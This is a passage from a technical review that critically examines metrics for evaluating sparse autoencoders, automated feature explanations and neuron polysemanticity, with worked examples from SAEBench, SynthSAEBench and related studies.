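$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{4(4^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

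where $d$ is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. Moving the second-placed item to last place gives 0.4, so even the "broad agreement" on very different designs leaves room for large changes of order. A correlation of 0.08 is close to the zero expected from unrelated rankings. In one case, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, although they are versions of the same test.

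The variance results suggest that noise explains much of the disagreement between similar variants, but the correlation alone can't rule out that the metrics measure different properties. Some of the 0.44 may also come from near-duplicates, since the average includes the same metrics at several settings.

### Synthetic data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known. Each activation is a sum of about 34 of 16,384 features, and each feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is.

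Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on these data and gave each one two scores against the true features. The first is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents and features, paired to maximize the total similarity of their directions. The second, F1, combines precision, which is how often the feature is present when its latent is active, with recall, which is how often the latent is active when the feature is present. Chanin then built synthetic versions of the benchmark tasks and correlated the autoencoders' results on them with these two scores.

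Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. Tasks about the rarer features served as a control, because a score based on features the autoencoder hasn't learned should not correlate with its quality. The table gives rank correlations with the similarity of directions.

| Benchmark task | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
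|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, learned features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, rare features (1, 4, 16) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, learned features (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, learned features (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing behaves as a quality metric should, but its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, while the similarity of directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

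SCR with 500 latents ranks autoencoders in nearly the reverse of the correct order. With ten latents, its ranking correlates well with the correct one, but a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so removing ten also removes other latents that the classifier uses.

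With ten latents, TPP rose during training but had no correlation with the truth, while with 500 latents it fell during training but had a correlation of 0.60. At least for TPP, a falling score does not reliably show that a setting is worse. The stronger evidence against TPP is that it tracks quality better on features the autoencoder was not expected to learn.

The results also depend on the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants, in which features were active half as often, 1.5 times as often, or with more variable strength. Across the trained autoencoders, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, depending on the variant. When the deliberately damaged autoencoders and the perfect one were included, TPP on learned features had correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 on the variants, compared with 0.18 on the original data. These figures are rough because each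 variant had only five trained autoencoders and one seed for the tasks, but the near-zero result for TPP may be specific to the original data set.

### What the audit leaves standing

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable metric, probably because it has many tasks and trains its classifiers more carefully. But sae-probes tests only the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, and not the decoder, which determines the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. In another test, on a smaller Gemma autoencoder, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, which made the dictionary wrong but left every activation unchanged.

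| Metric | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The ruined dictionary still received full marks on the most stable probing metrics, but its SCR score fell to zero. Its TPP score also fell, though the original score had an uncertainty of 0.029. A researcher who follows the audit's advice therefore needs RAVEL or a reconstruction measure alongside sae-probes, but RAVEL did not reliably rank close variants.

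The original benchmark paper answers some of the criticism. Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on removing 20 latents because people can inspect that many. They reported that differences between designs were consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, where the audit found SCR's worst correlation. They also warned that some metrics were noisy and advised against combining them into one score. These points don't explain SCR's decline during training, which also occurred with 10 and 20 latents on both BatchTopK autoencoders. Researchers still report both SCR and TPP, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026).

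Good results on synthetic data are also limited evidence about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because its activations are sums of separate directions, as autoencoders assume. A design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model, but it could still fail there after doing well on the benchmark if real concepts have a different structure.

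On the synthetic data, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction, which supports the original reversal without relying on SCR or TPP. But the data contain the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka training was designed to capture. On real models, the best evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders is the large drop in absorption, which the audit did not examine but Jin and colleagues reproduced across five training runs. That supports choosing Matryoshka over BatchTopK to keep general concepts intact. It doesn't help choose between two Matryoshka variants, because differences between them on most of these metrics would mainly reflect the seed if each were trained only once.

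## Whether a written explanation of a feature is any good

Tens of thousands of latents are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models label them. One model, the explainer, reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "mathematical equations". A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent is active on other texts, and the autointerpretability score measures how good those predictions are. Karvonen and colleagues include such a score in SAEBench, and its average over many latents barely changed when Chanin repeated the measurement. Scores for single latents are much less stable. A network with random weights can also reach a high average.

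### Four scores for one description

Researchers at OpenAI introduced this procedure for neurons in 2023 and tested descriptions by simulation. The scorer reads the description and predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the actual activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

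Making a prediction for every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, later proposed two tests that take less. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some of the tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

The fourth score, purity, tests whether strong activation is specific to the described concept. The scorer rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each text expresses the concept. Researchers drop the texts rated 1 and check whether the latent is more active on those rated 2 than on those rated 0.

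Suppose the description is "algebraic equations" and the scorer gives one prediction per text:

| Text | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| First equation | 9 | 7 |
| Second equation | 8 | 8 |
| Third equation | 7 | 9 |
| Three other texts | 0 | 0 |

Over all six texts, the correlation is 94/98, or 0.96, and detection is perfect. With the same description and predictions, the correlation over the three equations alone is −1, because the scorer put them in reverse order.

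Bricken, Templeton and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) that OpenAI's test mixed a neuron's strongest examples with random text. A sparse latent is inactive on most random text, so such a test mainly measures whether the scorer can tell strong activation from none. They instead took half of their examples from across the latent's whole range of activation.

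One latent in Pythia-160M shows how far detection and simulation scores can diverge. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a model explain the latent five times, each time from a different random set of example texts. Three of the five descriptions read "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the other two were similar. All five scored 0.650 on detection. On simulation, the three identical descriptions scored 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, and the other two scored 0.498 and −0.177.

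Some of this spread probably comes from how the study ran the simulation. The study describes simulation as a token-level test, but its prompt has the scorer give one number per text. If each score rests on about ten texts, scores for unrelated predictions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment, from autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time. The texts came from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code. For the sampled examples, they drew ten texts five times from the 100 on which a latent was most active. The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, and a model reworded each description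 three times. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance of scores within each latent is 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when the latents' averages differ less than expected from noise alone.

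| Varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Sampled examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
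| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores stay reliable when only the wording of a description changes, so they respond to its meaning. Detection scores also stay reliable when the explainer changes. The reliability of simulation and purity scores falls to about zero when the example texts are replaced with new ones.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change, but their low ICC values may reflect their version of the test more than fuzzing in general. Their fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If almost every latent scores near chance, there are few real differences between latents for the ICC to measure.

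The near-zero values for simulation also need a qualification. The table shows the average simulation score in each of the five draws.

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The average scores for each draw, taken over 159 or more latents, differ widely and fall in the same order for two unrelated models. They would be nearly equal if each latent had its own independent draws, so something must be common to all latents within a draw, perhaps a random seed that picks the same positions from every latent's ranked list of texts. The ICC counts such a shared shift as unreliability, even though it leaves the order of the latents unchanged.

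### Stable averages and unstable top tens

The order of the latents matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick a few for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring latents under different conditions. They divided the Jaccard overlap between two such lists by the overlap expected from random selection, which for the top $k$ of $N$ latents is about $k/(2N-k)$. A result of 1 means the lists overlap only as much as expected by chance.

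The average detection score on Apertus was stable, between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, but the top ten latents changed from draw to draw. Two draws had on average only 0.6 of their top ten in common, 0.99 times the overlap expected by chance. For simulation, the overlap was 0.97 times chance on Apertus and 0.82 times chance on Pythia, which a shift shared by all latents cannot explain. When only the wording changed on Pythia, by contrast, about nine of the top ten latents by detection stayed the same.

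The detection score is coarse, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Each latent is scored on yes-or-no answers for ten activating texts and ten others, so its score can only move in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between Apertus latents was also about 0.05 in this experiment, so many latents must have tied, and changing a single answer could move a latent past a large group of others. Using more texts per latent would reduce this problem.

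A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. On Apertus, detection had an ICC of 0.85 across the two explainers, but their top tens had only two or three latents in common, which is 6.07 times the overlap expected by chance.

Disagreement between corpora is harder to interpret because it can reflect a real property of the latent. One Pythia latent received the description "Specific bacterial species, often in the context of infection" on the Pile and a description of computer viruses on GitHub code. The simulation scores were 0.874 and 0.793, so both descriptions worked, and the latent may represent a broader idea of infection. The explainer described another latent as descriptions of products and services on the Pile, with a score of 0.813, and as disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, with a score of only 0.444. Wikipedia contains few product descriptions, so a latent for them could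 look different there.

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the disagreement, because reliability remained poor even between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text. That supports their view that some of the disagreement is noise. However, changing the corpus also changes the example texts, so this comparison includes the instability from sampling. Separating the effect of the corpus from that of sampling would require several draws from each corpus.

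### Pipeline choices and autoencoder design

The study also compared three autoencoder designs (standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with everything else fixed. On all four scores and in both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the design did. In the full breakdown, design accounted for at most 2% of the variance on Pythia and at most 15% on Apertus, for detection. The main text gives the 15% figure as 11%, but the conclusion is the same.

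These shares depend on how widely each choice varies. Four corpora that include both encyclopedia articles and source code will produce more variance than two collections of web pages, and the comparison sets the combined variance from four pipeline choices against the variance from one design choice. The finding casts the most doubt on comparisons between papers, which often differ in several choices at once. Two autoencoders in the same paper normally go through the same pipeline, and any shift that affects both equally cancels out.

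Even within one study, a ranking that appears to depend on the score can be unreliable. On Apertus, BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka on detection (0.700 to 0.619) but lower on simulation (0.508 to 0.675). In the experiment on explainers, what appears to be the same BatchTopK autoencoder, again with Gemini Flash, scored 0.617 on detection and 0.672 on simulation, almost exactly the Matryoshka values. Some unexplained difference between the experiments therefore changed the averages as much as the change of design did.

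### Getting the answer right without the description

A useful score must be reliable, but it should also depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that it is possible to do very well on some tests while ignoring the description.

Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts latents and their descriptions. Neuronpedia cuts each activating example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest token is in the middle of 91.3% of them. The marks on activating examples nearly always include the middle token, while the marks on non-activating examples almost never do. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating examples) of 0.979. The language models that had read the descriptions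 averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from its code. When Chen instead assumed that the marks on the non-activating examples were in random positions, the rule scored 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

It is less clear whether the language models took these shortcuts. The scorers rarely followed the middle-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, but each saw only 16 such examples. Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on passages cut at random positions from web text. The average fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the random passages, though the passages also differed in length and in their share of activating examples. The latents ranked in a broadly similar order on both sets (rank correlation 0.73).

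On the random passages, the average fell to 0.013 when the scorer received descriptions of other latents. This control is easy to run and shows that the scorer was using the descriptions, but it can't show that the network learned the patterns they describe.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested that by training autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with random weights. They used models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of them:

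- The first kept Pythia's original weights from before any training.
- The second replaced all the trained weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix.
- The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, along with the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits.

The experiment also included a noise control, for which the score should fail. This control used the trained model but gave it a new random vector for every token, so a word had a different embedding each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

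In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The noise control's low scores also make it less likely that Chen's shortcuts explain the high scores, because the same pipeline built the control's examples, and a scorer that relied on the pattern of marks should have done well on those too.

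The latents themselves were different. Many of those from random networks respond to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $i$. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

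In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. But entropy alone does not measure quality, since the noise control also had consistently high entropy. The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning they responded to many different tokens and a description still predicted their responses. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse scores.

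### The earlier one-layer result

Bricken and colleagues had used a similar control in 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on its MLP activations. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others, which the researchers could not make much sense of, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code. They concluded that training had given the model richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

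Heap and colleagues cite this study as finding that autointerpretability scores separate trained from random one-layer models, and they attribute the difference from their own results to model size. In their experiments, random models scored relatively poorly at small sizes, such as Pythia-70M, but came closer to trained models at larger sizes.

Larger models also had larger dictionaries, from about 33,000 latents for the smallest model to 262,000 for the largest, because Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream. They suggest that larger dictionaries contain more specific latents, which are easier to describe. But when they cut the dictionary for Pythia-1B to two latents per dimension and also reduced the number of active latents, the scores remained similar. Dictionary size therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole trend.

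The studies differ in the activations they use as well as in size. The residual stream carries each token's embedding directly past the random layers, which should make single-token latents easy to find. MLP activations have no such path. Even so, both studies found many single-token latents in random networks. Bricken and colleagues gave more weight to the latents they could not interpret, whereas an average score counts the simple ones in full.

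### Whether the score is wrong

If a latent responds only to the word "papers", that word is a correct and useful description of it. A scorer given this description can predict the latent's activations, so a high score is accurate even if the network is random. On this view, the autoencoder has found structure that was already in the text.

Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random weights would not destroy such structure. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few active concepts $z$, each with its own direction in a matrix $D$, plus a little noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

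$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

After an input passes through a random network, the same few concepts are active but in new directions, which an autoencoder can learn instead. Random networks may also add apparent structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs with sparser latents than the original vectors required. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in transformers.

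This defence justifies the score as a measure of how well a description predicts activations, but it does not support the common use of a high average as evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. Other results also cast doubt on that use. Karvonen and colleagues found that a trained Pythia-1B had only slightly higher autointerpretability scores than an untrained version, but much better results on sparse probing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Even when random projections fixed each latent's activation pattern, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

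The defence also depends on the descriptions being good, and some descriptions of latents in random networks are not. One latent in a random version of Pythia-6.9B responds to the letters "lat" in words such as "latimes" and "Dovlatov". The explainer's description was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which would fit almost any text.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without written descriptions. It shows a language model five texts, one of which does not activate the latent, and asks the model to identify that one. This avoids bad descriptions, but the larger problem remains, since a latent for the word "papers" would probably pass easily whether or not the network had learned anything.

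A test of what the latent does to the network's output is more promising. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, without information about how later parts of the network use them. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that if a latent's effects on the output make sense, this must be a property of the model. They asked a language model to judge from a latent's description whether the latent would make a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

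## Scores for how many concepts a neuron represents

A short description fits a neuron or latent best when that unit responds to only one concept. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders need to check whether latents do this more often than neurons. But nobody can measure polysemanticity directly, because that would require a complete list of concepts.

### Why nobody can simply count the concepts

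A formal definition by Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, shows the difficulty. Suppose every input belongs to exactly one of the sets $C_1, \dots, C_m$, and each set stands for a concept. A neuron is monosemantic if, for one of these sets,

$$\text{active}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in C_j \\ 0 & \text{if } x \notin C_j \end{cases}$$

The definition needs a threshold for "active", and researchers have not agreed on one. People also have to draw up the sets, and earlier studies used from about 100 to 100,000 concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some concepts may have no natural human description. A list written by people may therefore omit some that a model uses.

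Suppose a neuron is active on every picture of a cat or a dog and on nothing else. It is polysemantic if the list of concepts has separate entries for cats and dogs, but monosemantic if the list has a single entry for mammals and the data contain no other mammals. A neuron active only on cats meets the definition of monosemantic on the finer list but not on the coarser one, because it is inactive on some mammals.

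*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as dice and poetry, from "faceted" ones, which respond to related things such as knives, forks and spoons. But it acknowledges that nobody has an objective test of what counts as related.

Even with agreed categories, the formula matters. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on the same units of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One measure uses a unit's average activation on a class, $\mu_A$, and on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

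$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one in ten images of its class and on one in 1,000 other images, and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 1 for its class and 0.01 for other images, so it scores 0.98 out of a possible 1. Among the roughly 720,000 images from 1,000 classes that Gale and colleagues used, such a unit would be active on about 72 images from its class and 720 from other classes. The most selective units they found also missed many images of their class, responded to many images from other classes, or both.

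### Clusters, similarity and overlap

Without an agreed list of concepts, researchers use indirect scores. One approach clusters the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and treats several clusters as a sign of several concepts. Another measures how similar those examples are on average. Both ignore weaker activations. A third approach measures how much the neurons active for one concept overlap with those active for another.

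Average similarity cannot distinguish two clear concepts from one vague one. Suppose four pictures form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between them. Two of the six possible pairings have a similarity of 1, so the average is 1/3. Four pictures that all have a similarity of 1/3 to one another give the same average.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applied three scores to the neurons of DINOv2, an image model, and to units from 11 methods that try to separate the neurons' concepts. Coherence measures how similar the examples that activate a unit most strongly are to each other. The judges' rank comes from three AI models that looked at those examples. The simulation score measures how well a one-concept description predicts activations on all the images.

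| Units | Judges' rank (of 12) | Coherence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 9 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Principal components | 5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| Semi-NMF, a matrix factorisation | 1 | 51.2 | 25.7 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 7 | 52.1 | 30.2 |
| DUNE, their own method | 2 | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Principal components are more monosemantic than the original neurons on two of the three scores, but less monosemantic on coherence. The method the judges rated highest ranks only fifth on coherence and seventh on simulation. DUNE does well on all three scores, so its advantage over the original neurons does not depend on which one is used.

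### An index built from clusters

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) uses clustering to compute a polysemanticity index for neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each neuron, Gupta and Kumar took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and clustered the vectors. They then computed three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second best. They rescaled each score so that 0.5 meant chance, then multiplied the three to get the index.

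The ranking of neurons depends heavily on the number of patches. The ranking from 50 patches correlated at only 0.21 with the ranking from 10 and 0.42 with the ranking from 40. The 40 strongest patches are all among the 50 strongest, so adding ten weaker ones reordered many neurons. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless call the rankings robust to reasonable changes. When they switched to another text encoder, the new description scores for 200 neurons correlated at about 0.21 with the old ones. The encoder affects one of the index's three components, so the whole index may change less.

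The chance level for cluster separation is also doubtful. Gupta and Kumar estimate it by rotating the vectors at random, but a rotation preserves every distance between them and therefore the clusters. Every neuron should then score about 0.5 on this component. But they report that this component perfectly separates real neurons from chance in the network's last block, so something else in the procedure must produce the difference.

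A neuron that responds to mammals could score high on this index, because cats and dogs form separate clusters with separate labels and names. The number of concepts the index counts depends on how detailed its labels and descriptions are.

### Separating the word from its meaning

If a neuron is active for both a lender and a riverside, the usual explanation is superposition. But both can be called a "bank", and the neuron may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither:

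| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) twice: $S_{wm}$ | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside): $S_w$ |
| Different word | "bank" and "lender": $S_m$ | "bank" and "kick": $S_0$ |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of texts in which people had marked each word's meaning. In nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they recorded the MLP neurons' activations at the target word and measured how much the activations overlapped, mainly by cosine similarity. On average, $S_{wm}$ was highest, followed by $S_w$, $S_m$ and $S_0$, so a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. To measure the difference, they computed

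$$R = \frac{S_w - S_m}{S_{wm} - S_0}$$

Suppose a shared word adds $w$ to the overlap and a shared meaning adds $m$. Then $S_w - S_m = w - m$ and $S_{wm} - S_0 = w + m$, so

$$R = \frac{w-m}{w+m}, \qquad \frac{w}{m} = \frac{1+R}{1-R}$$

A ratio of 0 means the word and its meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 0.5 means the word contributes three times as much as the meaning. The last column below shows the result of this formula for the lowest ratio in each model.

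| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer | $w/m$ at lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 1.7 |

The ratio stayed above zero in every layer of every model. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA process text from left to right, so at the word "bank" they can't use a later mention of a river. But BERT and ELECTRA process the whole sentence at once and still show the effect.

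The comparison is uneven because pairs with the same word match exactly, while synonyms match only approximately in meaning. Better synonyms might raise $S_m$ and lower the ratio. Ait Hou and Hwa also compare the ratio with that of the token embeddings, to show that the effect doesn't come only from the models' input. In the left-to-right models, the first layer's ratio exceeds this baseline, but GPT-2's is already below it in the second layer, at 0.63. This is consistent with an effect that starts with the input and fades as the model computes the meaning.

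The effect carries over to sparse autoencoders. Depending on the model and layer, 18 to 36% of the latents active for a word responded about equally to both its meanings, and using a dictionary four times as large hardly changed this. The percentage again depends on the averaging method. In GPT-2's last layer, an average of 18.4 latents were active per word, and an average of 3.9 of them did not distinguish the meanings, which is 21%. The study reports 28.9%, presumably because it calculated a percentage for each word and then averaged those percentages.

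### Why 57% and 10% can both be right

Ait Hou and Hwa report that for neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs share a word form. They then correct the score $P$ itself:

$$P_{adj} = P_{raw} - R\,\bar{P}\,F$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the layer's average score, and $F$ is 1 for "form detectors" and 0 for other neurons. A word's form detectors are the 50 neurons that respond to it most consistently and specifically, regardless of its meaning. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers.

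The 57% is a percentage of pairs, whereas the 6.5% and 10.4% are percentages of neurons. Suppose each of 100 flagged neurons has 100 activating pairs, of which 57 share a word and 43 combine unrelated words. Then 57% of all pairs share a word, but every neuron still responds to unrelated words, so all 100 remain polysemantic. The correction also doesn't affect neurons that aren't form detectors, however many of their pairs share a word.

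The 57% figure supports the claim that, for words with several meanings, much of the evidence behind a polysemantic label comes from repeated words. It does not mean that 57% of the labels are wrong, and Ait Hou and Hwa warn against using it as a general rate. The figure also depends on the mix of pairs in the test. Their data contain about 40,700 pairs that share only a word and as many that share neither word nor meaning. If the 57% comes from these pairs, even a neuron equally active on both kinds would give 50%.

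The smaller figures support the claim that this correction removes at most about one label in ten. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a conservative lower bound, since a longer list of form detectors could reclassify more neurons. But they do not define the standard score they start from, which makes both results hard to reproduce.

### Whether a neuron for a word is polysemantic

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that a neuron's response to a word form is not evidence of superposition. This is convincing as a claim about causes, because both uses of "bank" reach the model as the same token. A neuron can respond to that token before the model has distinguished the two meanings, without compressing anything.

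However, the argument covers only neurons that respond to one word, and much of the evidence concerns "sense-blind" neurons, which respond similarly to a word's two meanings. One latent in GPT-2 small is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say it represents word form, but its activity can't identify which of those words is present. Classifiers recognised the word from sense-blind neurons with about 85% accuracy, but did about as well with randomly chosen neurons.

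Form detectors are better evidence, because Ait Hou and Hwa selected them for responding to a specific word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of them were sense-blind, which means their average activations for the word's two meanings differed by less than half a standard deviation. With about ten sentences per meaning, a neuron that ignored meaning would count as sense-blind only about 70% of the time, so almost all the form detectors may ignore meaning. But many ordinary neurons could count as sense-blind just as often, so the 67.3% is hard to interpret without their rate.

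In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) count the same behaviour as a failure. They give an autoencoder one sentence about astronauts in space and another about the space between someone's teeth. If the most active latent on "space" is the same in both sentences, they record an error, even if that latent detects the word perfectly.

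The two studies divide concepts at different levels, as with cats, dogs and mammals. A latent for "space" is monosemantic if concepts are words and polysemantic if they are meanings. The choice depends on the purpose, and someone who wants to edit only one meaning needs the finer division. When Ait Hou and Hwa limited ROME edits to neurons that distinguish meanings, their measure of selectivity rose from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant gain.

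### Whether monosemantic neurons help or hinder

In 2024, two research groups disagreed about whether training should encourage monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues had observed that disabling a neuron for French did less damage in larger models. They proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. To find such neurons during training, they scored each activation $z$ by its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance:

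$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

This score detects rare, strong activations but does not count concepts. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the inputs that activate it each score about 99, whether those inputs are all in French or half are about dice and half about poetry.

Discouraging the highest-scoring neurons while fine-tuning the language model BERT raised its average on a set of language tests from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 after tuning. A cruder method, which increased the score in the image model, also raised BERT's average, to 79.8. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing neurons during training rather than from making them less monosemantic.

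Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion with other measures. One measure multiplies a neuron's input bias by the length of its input weight vector. In a simplified model, this product falls as the number of concepts rises. By this measure, they found that monosemanticity had no consistent relation to model size, and that training on human preferences raised it in the earlier layers of GPT-2 models.

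Llama models have no bias terms, so Yan and colleagues instead measured how much activations differed between inputs. During preference training, they penalized similar activations. An AI judge then accepted 56% of Llama-2-7B's responses on a toxicity test, up from 44%, but the gain for Llama-3-8B was only one percentage point.

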